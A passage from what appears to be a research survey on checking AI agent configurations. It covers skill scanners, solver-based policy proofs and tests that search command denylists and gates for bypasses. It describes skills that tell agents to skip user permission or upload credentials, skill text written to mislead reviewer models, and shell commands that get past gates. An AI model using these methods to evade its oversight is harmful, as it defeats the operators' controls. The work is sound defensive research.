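| skill-scanner, rules only | 2% | 14% |
| skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| Both scanners with GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 with the oversight definitions | 61% | 71% |

On a larger sample of 1,600 lines, the rules alone caught 1.6% and 28%, so Sanko and Tian give the range for rules as 2% to 28%.

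The difference between 46% and 61% is uncertain because there were only 61 loosening lines, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in precision is much larger. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 raised nearly three false flags for every correct one, while the same model with the oversight definitions raised fewer than one false flag for every two correct ones.

### Choosing the question

Sanko and Tian conclude that the question, not the model, limits the scanners. Their comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. They marked the answers by the same definitions they gave GPT-5.4, while the scanners had been built to look for attacks. GPT-5.4 also judged one preselected line at a time with a little context, whereas the scanners had to find the line in a whole file. Some of the improvement may come from that narrower task.

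Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the same idea. They added two passages to skill-vetter's instructions, one against dismissing an attack for reasons such as the absence of code and one against treating ordinary logins, installations or poor documentation as attacks. They left the rest of skill-vetter and its backends unchanged. With GPT-5.4, on 150 benign and 150 malicious skills that were new to the test, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6. F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of dataset and backend. In the ninth, Qwen3.6 on the unfamiliar dataset, misses rose from 109 to 114.

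The two studies would even differ on what counts as a mistake. Yang and colleagues describe a skill that tells the agent not to ask the user for permission before the next phase of a task. If a detector flags this instruction, they count it as a false alarm because the instruction serves the skill's purpose. Under Sanko and Tian's definitions, the instruction would probably be a loosening directive, so flagging it would be correct. Both classifications are reasonable, given the different questions the researchers were studying.

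Someone reviewing a configuration should ask about the protected property. For the skill in the example deployment, that means asking whether an agent that follows the skill, with these permissions, could send the contents of the credentials file off the machine. The answer doesn't depend on what the skill's author intended. NVIDIA presents SkillSpector as an answer to a broader question, "Is this skill safe to install?" A sensible reviewer might answer yes to that, since attaching files to a fault report has an innocent purpose. The $100 refund limit needs a separate question, which is whether any text tells the agent to skip the manager's approval or to assume it.

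ClawHub, the public hub for the agent OpenClaw, already checks more than whether a skill is malicious. Its review uses findings from SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard, and OpenClaw describes the main question as coherence, meaning whether a skill's powers are "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". This would catch a weather skill that requests passwords. It could still pass a skill whose powers are proportionate in general but dangerous in one company's project folder.

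The test data have the same limitation. Yang and colleagues excluded skills that were risky without malicious intent and skills whose intent was unclear, because the detectors don't distinguish these categories. This removed 54 skills from the two datasets of published skills. A skill can allow a bypass even if its author meant no harm, so some of the excluded skills may be the kind that the owner of a configuration is looking for. Both studies also tested skills on their own, so neither measured how well a model can read a skill together with a permission list and a sandbox setting.

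### What false alarms cost

Malicious skills are rare on public hubs, so even a checker with a low false-alarm rate would mostly flag harmless ones. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. If skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 performed as well on those skills as in their tests, it would catch about 146 of the 157 and block about 6,200 harmless skills, or 42 for every malicious one it caught. Clearing the harmless skills at five minutes each would take a person more than 500 hours.

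Hubs already show warnings on this scale. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its reports. Users who see that warning on nearly half of skills will probably start ignoring it, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. Running a second scanner doesn't settle whether a skill is safe, because scanners rarely agree. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners all flagged the same 33 skills out of 27,111.

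Small models can block more benign skills. In the tests for *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), skill-scanner with Qwen3:8B, a model small enough to run locally, blocked 40 of 60 benign skills (67%). Yang and colleagues measured 17.8% with Qwen3.6, but they tested different skills, so the model may not explain the whole gap.

The largest group of false alarms in the six-detector study, 36% of the findings the researchers examined, concerned access to credentials or local settings. One detector blocked a phone-call service's skill because the skill sent an access key back to the service that had issued it. To judge such a case, a reviewer must know whose data the skill uses and where it goes. The owner of a single deployment can supply these facts. In the example, the owner could give the reviewer the address of the company host and a note of what the host does with uploads.

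Sanko and Tian found that between 13% and 29% of the scanners' flags fell on lines that *tighten* oversight, such as an instruction never to overwrite a file silently. An owner who deletes one of these lines to clear the false alarm weakens the configuration.

### Text written to mislead the reviewer

A model that reviews a skill has to read text that the skill's author controls. The author can offer an innocent explanation for a dangerous step or address the reviewer directly. Reviewers have already missed threats by trusting this text. One skill's author told users to run a script from an outside site, saying the skill needed it to work. DeepSeek-V4 treated this as a normal installation step and reported no threat. In another case, AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt-injection finding because it treated the skill's own instruction file as trusted.

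Attackers can also put the harmful part where the reviewer doesn't look. Yang and colleagues list published attacks that use images, bundled models or obfuscated scripts, and others that spread the harmful behaviour over several skills so that each one passes. Long files can also go unread. In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner and its model both missed the attack, the instructions exceeded the size limit and never reached the model. Yang and colleagues recommend treating unread content as uncertainty, not as evidence of malice. A company with a single third-party skill can do this by withholding approval until a person has read the rest.

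NVIDIA says that SkillSpector's prompt includes protections against skills that try to manipulate the analysis, but gives no measurements of how well they work. Restricting what the reviewer can do is more dependable. Yang and colleagues let skill-vetter's agent read and search files, but not run code, edit files or use the web. An attacker who misleads the agent gets a wrong verdict but can't make it take any other action.

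The effect of a misled model also depends on how the scanner combines it with rules. In skill-scanner's basic arrangement, the model can fail to add a finding but can't remove one that the rules produced, whereas SkillSpector's filter can remove it. With Qwen3.6, the filter reduced the share of benign skills blocked from 17.3% to 7.0%, but across the three backends it also cleared malicious skills in 109 cases where the rules alone would have blocked them. An owner can keep some of the benefit by using the filter to sort findings while still showing a person every severe finding from a rule.

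All six detectors have public source code, so an attacker can run them before publishing a skill and revise it until it passes. The skills in these tests came from fixed collections, and nobody rewrote them in response to a verdict. The miss rates would probably be higher against an attacker who did.

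## Proving what a policy allows with a solver

An attacker can revise a skill until a language model approves it, because the model evaluates only the text it is given. A proof about a policy covers every possible request, so rewording a request does not help the attacker.

The method uses one formula to describe the requests that the policy allows and another to describe the forbidden outcome. A solver searches for a request that satisfies both. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample, which the owner can read and try out. If none exists, no allowed request leads to the forbidden outcome in the *model of the system*, meaning the system as the formulas describe it.

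The usual program for this is an SMT (*satisfiability modulo theories*) solver, which handles formulas about numbers, text and patterns as well as true-or-false statements. It can run out of time on a hard formula, and then the policy's owner has neither a counterexample nor a proof.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, set out the translation for the permission rules of a cloud service. Each rule $\rho$ becomes a formula $F_\rho$ that is true of the requests it matches. The policy $P$ allows a request if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does:

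$$F_P = \Big(\bigvee_{\rho\,\in\,\text{allow}} F_\rho\Big) \wedge \neg\Big(\bigvee_{\rho\,\in\,\text{deny}} F_\rho\Big)$$

If $B$ describes the forbidden outcome, the solver checks whether $F_P \wedge B$ has a solution. The same technique can compare two versions of a policy. Any solution of $F_{\text{new}} \wedge \neg F_{\text{old}}$ is a request that the old version refused and the new one allows.

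### The example deployment as a formula

Suppose the company labels its credentials file secret and writes two rules for its agent. One permits sending data to the company host, and the other forbids sending anything labelled secret. Each request has an action $a$, a destination $d$ and a label $\ell$ on the data. The forbidden outcome is a request to send data with the secret label, so the solver receives

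$$\underbrace{(a=\text{send} \wedge d=\text{host})}_{\text{permit rule}} \wedge \underbrace{\neg(a=\text{send} \wedge \ell=\text{secret})}_{\text{forbid rule}} \wedge \underbrace{(a=\text{send} \wedge \ell=\text{secret})}_{\text{forbidden outcome}}$$

The last two parts contradict each other, so the formula has no solution. This means the policy permits no request that has the label, whatever the attacker gets the agent to propose.

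A person can see this without a solver in a small policy, but probably not in one with hundreds of rules, wildcards and exceptions. A solver is most useful when the rules leave a gap. If the agent could send data by file upload or chat message, but the forbid rule covered only uploads, the solver would return an example of the gap, such as a chat message labeled secret and sent to the company host.

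Now the company adds a tool that summarises documents. The agent gives it the credentials file, and the tool returns new text without a label.

| Request | Does the policy allow it? | Does it match the forbidden outcome as written? | Could credentials leave the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send project notes to the host | Yes | No | No |
| Send the credentials file, labelled secret, to the host | No | Yes | No, because the gate refuses |
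| Send the unlabelled summary to the host | Yes | No | Yes, if the summary quotes them |

The rules haven't changed, so the proof is still valid and no permitted request carries the secret label. But the company wants to protect the passwords and keys, and the label was only a stand-in for them. The proof implied they were protected only on the assumption that everything derived from the credentials file carries the label. The summariser made that assumption false, and the solver could not detect this because the assumption was never part of the formula.

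The company could make the tool's output inherit the label of its input. The gate would then block every summary that drew on the credentials file, including summaries that mention no password.

### From an undecidable problem to practical tools

The rules in the example stay fixed while the solver works, which makes its task much easier than the problem Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied in the 1970s. Their paper *On Protection in Operating Systems* describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights over the object. Commands can add or remove rights and create new rows and columns.

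Their *safety problem*, a general form of Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could access file X, is whether any sequence of commands can give someone a particular right to an object. In 1976, they proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system, under assumptions they described as "surprisingly weak". The proof makes the table imitate an arbitrary computer program and leak a right only if the program stops. An algorithm for the safety problem could therefore tell whether any given program will stop, which is impossible.

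The result means that no single method works for every system, but particular systems can still be analysed. Harrison and colleagues found restricted cases in which the problem is decidable. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that, in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

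Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original proof for the restricted case in which each command performs a single operation. The proof wrongly assumed that the analysis could ignore the removal of rights.

An agent that can edit its own permission file or install new tools resembles the 1976 model because its actions change what it can do next. Cloud permission checkers avoid the problem by holding the policy fixed and analyzing one request at a time.

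Amazon Web Services (AWS) built such a tool, Zelkova, for its customers' permission policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues presented it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova translates policies into formulas about strings, text patterns and numbers and gives them to several solvers, according to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a talk abstract on SoS-VO. Amazon's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) contrasts this with pattern matching, which can't support claims about all requests.

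Some questions can be slow to answer even when the policy is fixed. According to Backes and colleagues, Zelkova solves a PSPACE-complete problem, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast on every input.

The user of a solver must also decide what to prove. AWS built a feature on Zelkova that stops customers from accidentally making their storage public, and it had to define "public" in a way that needed no information from the customer. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the definition treats the accounts, networks and users named in a policy as trusted and counts any access beyond that small set as public. The definition is awkward for ranges of internet addresses, because a range can contain a great many addresses.

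An owner may not think of the right property to check. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how AWS's IAM Access Analyzer addresses this by using a solver to produce a short list of statements about who has access to a resource. The owner can compare these statements with what they intended.

Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, with analysis in mind. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by some user on some resource under stated conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver's proofs are correct, its counterexamples are real, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer. *Cedar* (2024) reports that questions about the policies in several example applications took 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and solve.

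### Making labels follow the data

Agents need rules about the order of actions as well as rules about single requests. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined instruction files from open-source agent projects and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, such as running the tests before saving changes. Order also matters in the summariser example, because sending a summary is dangerous only after the agent has given the tool something secret.

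FAVA is a gate that represents the agent's task as a graph. A language model reads the task and lists the files, tools, destinations and conditions involved. Ordinary code then turns this list into nodes, with edges that show how data moves between them. Labels travel along the edges. If $H[v,\ell]$ means that label $\ell$ reaches node $v$, and $A[v,c]$ means that node $v$ has permission $c$, a ban on sending secrets becomes

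$$\forall v.\ \neg\big(H[v,\text{secret}] \wedge A[v,\text{send}]\big)$$

In the example, the credentials file, the summariser and the request to send would be three connected nodes. The label would reach the last node, so the solver would deny the request and return the path from the file as the reason. Only a step that the policy explicitly marks as trusted to remove a label, such as a redaction tool, can remove it. Summarising doesn't count as such a step in FAVA.

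The solver proves that the permissions it grants satisfy every encoded rule for this graph. The proof protects the real system only if every relevant action goes through the gate, the software behind the gate does no more than the gate permitted, and the translated policy and its list of trusted steps are correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, and it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It blocked 631 of the 638 actions it should have blocked, but also 69 of the 163 harmless ones. On OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, two benchmarks of ordinary written tasks, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. Blocking every action would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety, the same as FAVA.

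FAVA made no mistakes in the other 225 cases, but in 190 of those the researchers had attached the benchmark's own evidence of violations to the graph. Most of its errors came from the language model, which labelled harmless quotations as dangerous or mistook local operations for ones that send data out. The solver itself usually took less than a millisecond.

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, infers data flows from what a command does when it runs. It first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the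 requests.

When a command copies a file, the file's label goes with it. An agent may upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a secret file over the report, Tether blocks the same upload command. If a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A summary of the credentials file would therefore inherit the secret label, even if it contained no password.

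The policy is written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For a policy $\Pi$, a starting state $S_0$ and a description of bad states $\psi_{\text{bad}}$, the researchers prove

$$\forall \bar{a}.\ \neg\,\psi_{\text{bad}}\big(\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar{a})\big)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is any finite sequence of allowed actions and $\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0,\bar{a})$ is the state that it leads to. The proof works by induction. It shows that the property holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. A language model drafts the proof and Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model leads to a rejected proof and not to a false guarantee.

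Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for their policy of 24 rules, including that data labelled secret never reaches a host outside the local machine and network. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a weaker alternative, where a solver checks every sequence up to a fixed number of steps. Ten permissions and eight steps already give about 214 million sequences, and a check limited to eight steps doesn't cover a violation that takes nine.

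In tests on two collections of recorded agent sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. On the same sessions, Claude Code's model-based auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's policy to read, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless sessions.

These figures cover only sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these but can't yet follow their data. If these percentages are out of the same total, as the wording suggests, Tether fully models only about 36% of the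 first collection and 6% of the second.

The researchers also refined the policy by testing it repeatedly on traces from the benchmarks. The results therefore show that one policy can suit all of these tasks, but a policy written without seeing the sessions would probably do worse.

### Rules about approval and order

The company's $100 refund limit depends on an earlier event, the manager's approval. LEANGUARD is a gate for rules like this. Its rules can require that something happened at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held ever since some event (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, *LEANGUARD*, 2026). The gate allows an action if at least one rule permits it, the action meets every requirement, no rule prohibits it, and no rule causes an error.

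A refund rule could require a recorded approval for the exact amount and customer, valid for one use. A message from someone saying the manager has agreed would not count. LEANGUARD takes its evidence from the company's database and its own record of events, never from text that a tool returns or from the model's own claims.

How a policy system handles errors can affect security. *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so a faulty prohibition would block nothing. Cedar's validator is meant to catch unsafe policies before use. LEANGUARD instead refuses the action when an error occurs.

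Sankar and colleagues also wrote their policies in Lean. They proved that, for every possible history, the code making the decisions agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. Someone reviewing a rule can therefore rely on that definition without checking the code.

Tests of LEANGUARD used $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and five models from the Qwen family. Without LEANGUARD, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 sessions, and with it they carried out none. This confirms that LEANGUARD worked, but zero was the expected result because the same policy defined the violations. As a more independent measure, a language model compared each session with the original written policy. It flagged a violation in 9.7% of sessions without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%,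 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, the gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The agents also completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%, because the researchers had granted permission to read data but not to change it. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, so the agents still completed about 75% of the harmless ones, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

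### Turning a written policy into working rules

LEANGUARD's developers drafted its rules with a language model and corrected them by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), from the company Corners, automates more of this work. A model matches each sentence of a written policy to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and to the tools those conditions should restrict. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce.

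NOMOS checks that a rule can work before using it. In one case, the policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the tools that perform authentication, no conversation could have continued. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those tools.

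The rules are simple enough that NOMOS can check them without a solver or prover, by comparing each one with the tools' published descriptions and two small tables about the conditions. The check found faults of this type in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. After NOMOS merged duplicates and removed rules without a majority, 10 and 5 remained. Because the check considers one rule at a time, it misses pairs of rules that each block the tool the other needs.

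Yu and colleagues also used $\tau^2$-bench. Among calls that change something, such as a booking, the share that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Task success improved or stayed about the same. The baseline depends on how one reads the policy, and the airline's is 36.8% instead of 66.3% if a customer may confirm several changes at once.

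Repairing a rule can make an AI system less able to complete harmless tasks. In a test with a simulated Slack workspace, one rule relied on information that its tool never supplied, so the rule never blocked anything. NOMOS replaced the rule's condition with a broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Where a proof stops

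Before a solver can prove anything about a policy, someone has to translate the owner's intention into formulas, often from ambiguous prose. Vatsa and colleagues tested how well language models preserve a policy's meaning in translation by having them explain 587 AWS policies in plain English and then, in a new session, rebuild each policy from the explanation. They used an automated comparison to check whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests. The best model, a reasoning model, preserved the meaning in 93.7% of cases, while another reasoning model did so in 36.0%. Models without a reasoning mode ranged from 15.4% to 45.8%. The test was fairly easy, since each model worked from its own explanation.

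A mistranslated rule can pass every structural check. NOMOS once mistranslated an instruction to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The developers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded sessions, where it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. Owners can also check a translation by reviewing what the finished policy allows. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that describes the allowed requests in readable form, and it raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

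Even a correct translation covers only what the model of the system includes. LEANGUARD checks tool calls but not the agent's replies, so attacks that do harm through a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel sessions, compared with 41.0% without the gate. The model can also become outdated. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) notes that existing verification tools, including Zelkova, assume a complete policy, and that any extension means repeating the verification. The paper proposes a logic in which some proved properties survive the addition of new rules. The summariser would still be a problem, because it left the rules unchanged and changed the meaning of an unlabelled file.

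The running system must also behave as the model describes. Tether's proofs concern abstract actions, so they depend on a separate program, which Lean did not check, to translate operating-system calls into those actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested that program with an agent instructed to get past the monitor, on ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. The agent initially succeeded in 40% of its attempts because of faults in the translation program, including a failure to track one way of giving a file a second name. After two revisions, the agent's success rate fell to zero.

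## Running the configuration to search for bypasses

Sistla and colleagues found the faults in Tether's translation program by letting an agent attack the working monitor. A checker can test a whole configuration the same way, by trying to bring about the forbidden outcome in an isolated copy of the host and observing the result.

For each attempt, the checker proposes an action that might cause the outcome, often with a language model's help, and submits it to the gate. If the gate lets the action through, the copy carries it out. The checker then compares the copy's state before and after, and tests whether the policy forbids the change. In the earlier notation, it picks a sequence $s$ and finds out by experiment whether $\text{admit}_C(s)$ is true and whether $\text{run}_h(s)$ falls in $P$.

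In the example deployment, the company would copy the project folder and replace the credentials in the copy with a made-up string that appears nowhere else. A stand-in for the company host would record everything it received. The agent would then work through ordinary tasks with the third-party skill loaded. If the stand-in received a fault report containing the string, the check would have found the bypass that the rule scanner missed. Nobody would have needed to write a rule for it or judge the skill author's intentions. To check the refund limit, the company could connect the agent to a test payment system and look for refunds above $100 with no recorded approval.

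But the skill only tells the agent to attach the folder when it reports a fault. If nothing goes wrong during the test tasks, the agent files no report and the check finds nothing, so the choice of test tasks matters as much as the monitoring.

### What an observed effect proves

A model that judges whether a command is dangerous can be wrong about what the command does. Chen and Lin decided against using a second model to confirm the first one's proposals because both could make the same mistakes, such as inventing an option or relying on outdated usage. If the checker runs the command and a file disappears, the test has shown that the command can delete it.

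Observing effects also shows when a gate's refusal count overstates the harm it prevented. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, ran 65 scripts on a Linux machine full of decoy files and compared snapshots of the files before and after each run. The policy forbade 57 of the scripts. Without a gate, only 25 of those had an effect that the snapshots could detect, and with the gate none did. Counting refusals would give 57 successes, although the gate prevented observable harm in only 25 cases.

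The monitoring can fail too. Jing's snapshots couldn't account for the changes in 3 of 117 runs, because a file that a script creates while running doesn't appear in the earlier snapshot. One script emptied the results log, deleting 47 earlier results. The log was in a folder that the snapshots didn't cover, so the monitor recorded the script as having done nothing. In another run, the gate seemed to let an attack through because Jing had not fully restored the test machine after the previous run. A checker should therefore reset the copy before each comparison and keep its records where the tested programs can't reach them.

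A confirmed effect shows that the configuration can be bypassed on that host, but a failed search doesn't show that it can't be. The model may not have tried the right action, the copy may lack a program that the real machine has, or the monitor may be checking for the wrong thing. For example, a monitor that looks for the made-up string in its original form would miss an encoded version. Repeated failures can put a statistical limit on how often the same kind of attempt would succeed, but an attacker can try another kind.

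Developers can at least measure how many faults their tests would detect. Jing made 50 faulty versions of the gate and ran the tests on each. The tests detected 46 of the faults. The other four could have been in the gate from the start without causing any test to fail.

### How ShellSieve finds gaps in a denylist

Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a program that searches for gaps in the denylists of agents that work through a terminal. Finding a gap requires knowing what the list is meant to block. The list doesn't state this, so ShellSieve infers it from the rules. If a list blocks several commands that print the contents of a certain kind of file, ShellSieve assumes the list is meant to stop the agent from reading those files.

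Let $D_h(o)$ be the set of commands, with their arguments, that perform operation $o$ on host $h$, and let $B(L)$ be the set of commands that denylist $L$ rejects. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
L \text{ blocks } o &\iff D_h(o)\cap B(L)\neq\varnothing\\
L \text{ fully blocks } o &\iff L \text{ blocks } o \ \text{ and }\ D_h(o)\subseteq B(L)\\
L \text{ incompletely blocks } o &\iff L \text{ blocks } o \ \text{ and }\ D_h(o)\not\subseteq B(L)
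\end{aligned}
$$

A list blocks an operation if it rejects at least one way of performing it, and the block is incomplete if the list also misses at least one way. The paper's formula for "fully blocks" contains a stray negation, but its text gives this meaning. Operations the list ignores altogether don't count against it, since whoever wrote the list may have had no reason to forbid them.

ShellSieve covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. It works through the programs installed on the host and those named in the denylists. For each program, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads the manual, the help text and any entry for the program in a public catalogue of standard programs that attackers misuse. The model then proposes operations that the program could perform by itself, along with the arguments to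 use.

ShellSieve then validates each proposal by running it in a sandbox with new files and random tokens. To test reading, it puts a token in a file and checks whether the token appears in the program's output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file is gone. To test permission changes, it asks for a setting different from the original, so a program that does nothing can't pass. The validator ignores warnings and error codes, because a program can print an error and still disclose the token.

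Some proposals fail because of a small mistake, such as a missing quotation mark. ShellSieve sends these back to the model with the error output, and the model can revise the command up to five times or give up. Finally, ShellSieve compares the confirmed operations of each program with those that each denylist blocks. Any command that performs a blocked operation and isn't on the list counts as a bypass.

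### What 1,709 denylists missed

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public GitHub projects. Of the lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. They tested the lists against a standard installation of Debian Linux, which took three hours and $25 in model fees. Among the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% blocked it only partially, depending on the operation.

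Popular projects had the same problem. At least 44% of the lists in each group blocked an operation incompletely, whether the lists were grouped by project popularity or by agent. The most popular projects did somewhat better on four of the seven operations, but that group contained only 11 lists.

A professionally maintained list also had a gap. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and a user's allow rules can't silently approve anything on it. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a utility that can also run arbitrary code and comes with all the common Linux distributions. They confirmed the gap by experiment and reported it to Anthropic.

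The number of commands an author would have to add varies a great deal between operations.

| Operation | Commands to add, on average | Most for any list |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 40 |
| Change the owner | 11 | 12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 13 |

Fully blocking every operation that a list already tries to block takes 180 more commands on average and up to 603. The average is lower than for reading alone, probably because many lists cover only operations that need fewer additions, such as deletion. Adding all of these commands would close only the gaps that ShellSieve found on that installation, and installing another program could open a new one.

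Chen and Lin also looked for the causes. Less popular programs were more likely to be bypasses for every operation except deletion, which suggests that list authors hadn't thought of them. Programs that perform several operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. The researchers suggest that list authors leave such programs out on purpose because they also have harmless uses. That may be true, but a program that performs more operations also has more lists it could bypass.

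They rejected a third explanation, that authors miss programs whose dangerous abilities are not obvious. Among programs whose short public summary mentioned an operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. This comparison is weak evidence because many of the others could not have been bypasses. For example, most programs whose summary doesn't mention reading files can't read files at all, so few of them could be bypasses even if every author overlooked hidden abilities. A fairer test would compare only programs that can perform the operation.

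The headline figures also need careful interpretation. Someone who denies the usual command for deleting files may only want to prevent an honest mistake, and a list can do that without covering every alternative. A command missing from the denylist may also need approval. ShellSieve tests only the denylist, not the rest of the gate, so its bypasses lead to harm only if an allow rule, the user or a second model approves the command. The approval step offers some protection, though it is weak because users accept about 93% of permission prompts.

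In other respects, the figures are too low. The model can't generate every possible command, and ShellSieve counts only programs that perform the operation on their own. It also leaves out network operations, which would require simulated servers. For the company in the example, ShellSieve could find commands that read the credentials file despite a deny rule, but not ways to send the contents to the host.

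### Comparing verdicts with effects in eight agents

Chen and Lin assume that the gate applies its rules without error. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested whether a gate interprets a command the same way the machine does. In many coding agents, the gate is a program that reads a proposed command and compares it with the rules. If the gate approves the command, the agent passes the original text to the operating system's shell, which reads it again and may interpret it differently from the gate.

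ParseGap gives each test command to an agent's unmodified gate and records the verdict. Separately, it runs the command in an isolated container without a network connection and records which programs start and which files change. It reports a violation when the gate allows a command whose effects the reference policy forbids. A test command counts as an attack only if it produces a forbidden effect when it runs, which excludes commands that look dangerous but do nothing.

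Li tested eight coding agents and found 17 separate root causes, of which 15 were defects and two were permissive default settings. The violations occurred at three boundaries:

- **How the gate reads a command:** the gate and the shell divide the same text into different commands or words.
- **What a permitted program can do:** the gate reads the command correctly, but the program's arguments or settings lead to an effect that the policy forbids.
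- **Whether confinement still applies:** the command causes an effect that the sandbox chosen by the user would have prevented.

A few of the root causes, such as rules applied in the wrong order, fall outside these boundaries. Li reported the new defects privately to the vendors on 22 November 2026, with a 90-day window before publishing the details.

A gate that parses commands incorrectly has an ordinary software fault, which the vendor can patch. At the second boundary, bypasses occur even though every component works as designed. Li tested the gates on 55 cases in which programs on a read-only allowlist wrote files or started other programs. Every gate allowed some of them, from 9 for the best gate to 47 for the worst. More accurate parsing wouldn't help, because the gates already parse these commands correctly.

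To see whether the problems mattered in practice, Li had two language models operate the eight agents and asked them to run commands known to get past the gates. Forbidden effects occurred in 79 of 92 trials, including at least one for every combination of agent and model. In nine of the other 13, the model made no tool call. A gate blocked the original command in only two. Someone who counted only completed attacks would attribute the model's nine refusals to the configuration, though another model might not have refused. Because the prompts asked for the commands directly, the results show that the attacks can work but don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

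The reference policy covers changing files and starting programs. Li excluded attacks that only read files outside the project, and the container had no network access. A gate could therefore perform perfectly in ParseGap and still let an agent disclose the credentials file.

### A gate that executes what it approved

As a remedy, Li proposes ShellPlan, a gate that reads each command only once. It translates the text into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. If the policy allows the plan, ShellPlan starts those programs itself, without passing the text to a shell. It accepts only part of the shell's language and escalates the rest.

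The plan alone wouldn't solve the problem at the second boundary. An early prototype that did not examine arguments still allowed 32 of the 55 cases. The finished version specifies which options and how many arguments it accepts for each of about 20 common programs. It escalates anything outside these specifications, including options that nobody has considered, and never loosens the sandbox in response to an approval.

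Li proved that ShellPlan starts only the programs in an approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. Li also proved a limit on which files those programs can change, assuming that they behave as specified and that everything outside the project folder is trustworthy. To test part of these assumptions, Li examined 1,213 program options and found none that ShellPlan and the real program interpreted differently.

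ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Many of these were automatic variations of other commands, and the six collections overlap to an unknown extent, so far fewer than 4,174 of the cases are independent. Li built the gate and the test framework. Li found 14 security faults in two rounds of line-by-line review of earlier versions. The third round produced no successful attack on the final version, but revealed an unusual folder arrangement in which ShellPlan could overwrite protected project data.

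Li then compared gates on complete tasks, using ten language models. Each model faced nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Typical time spent on checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
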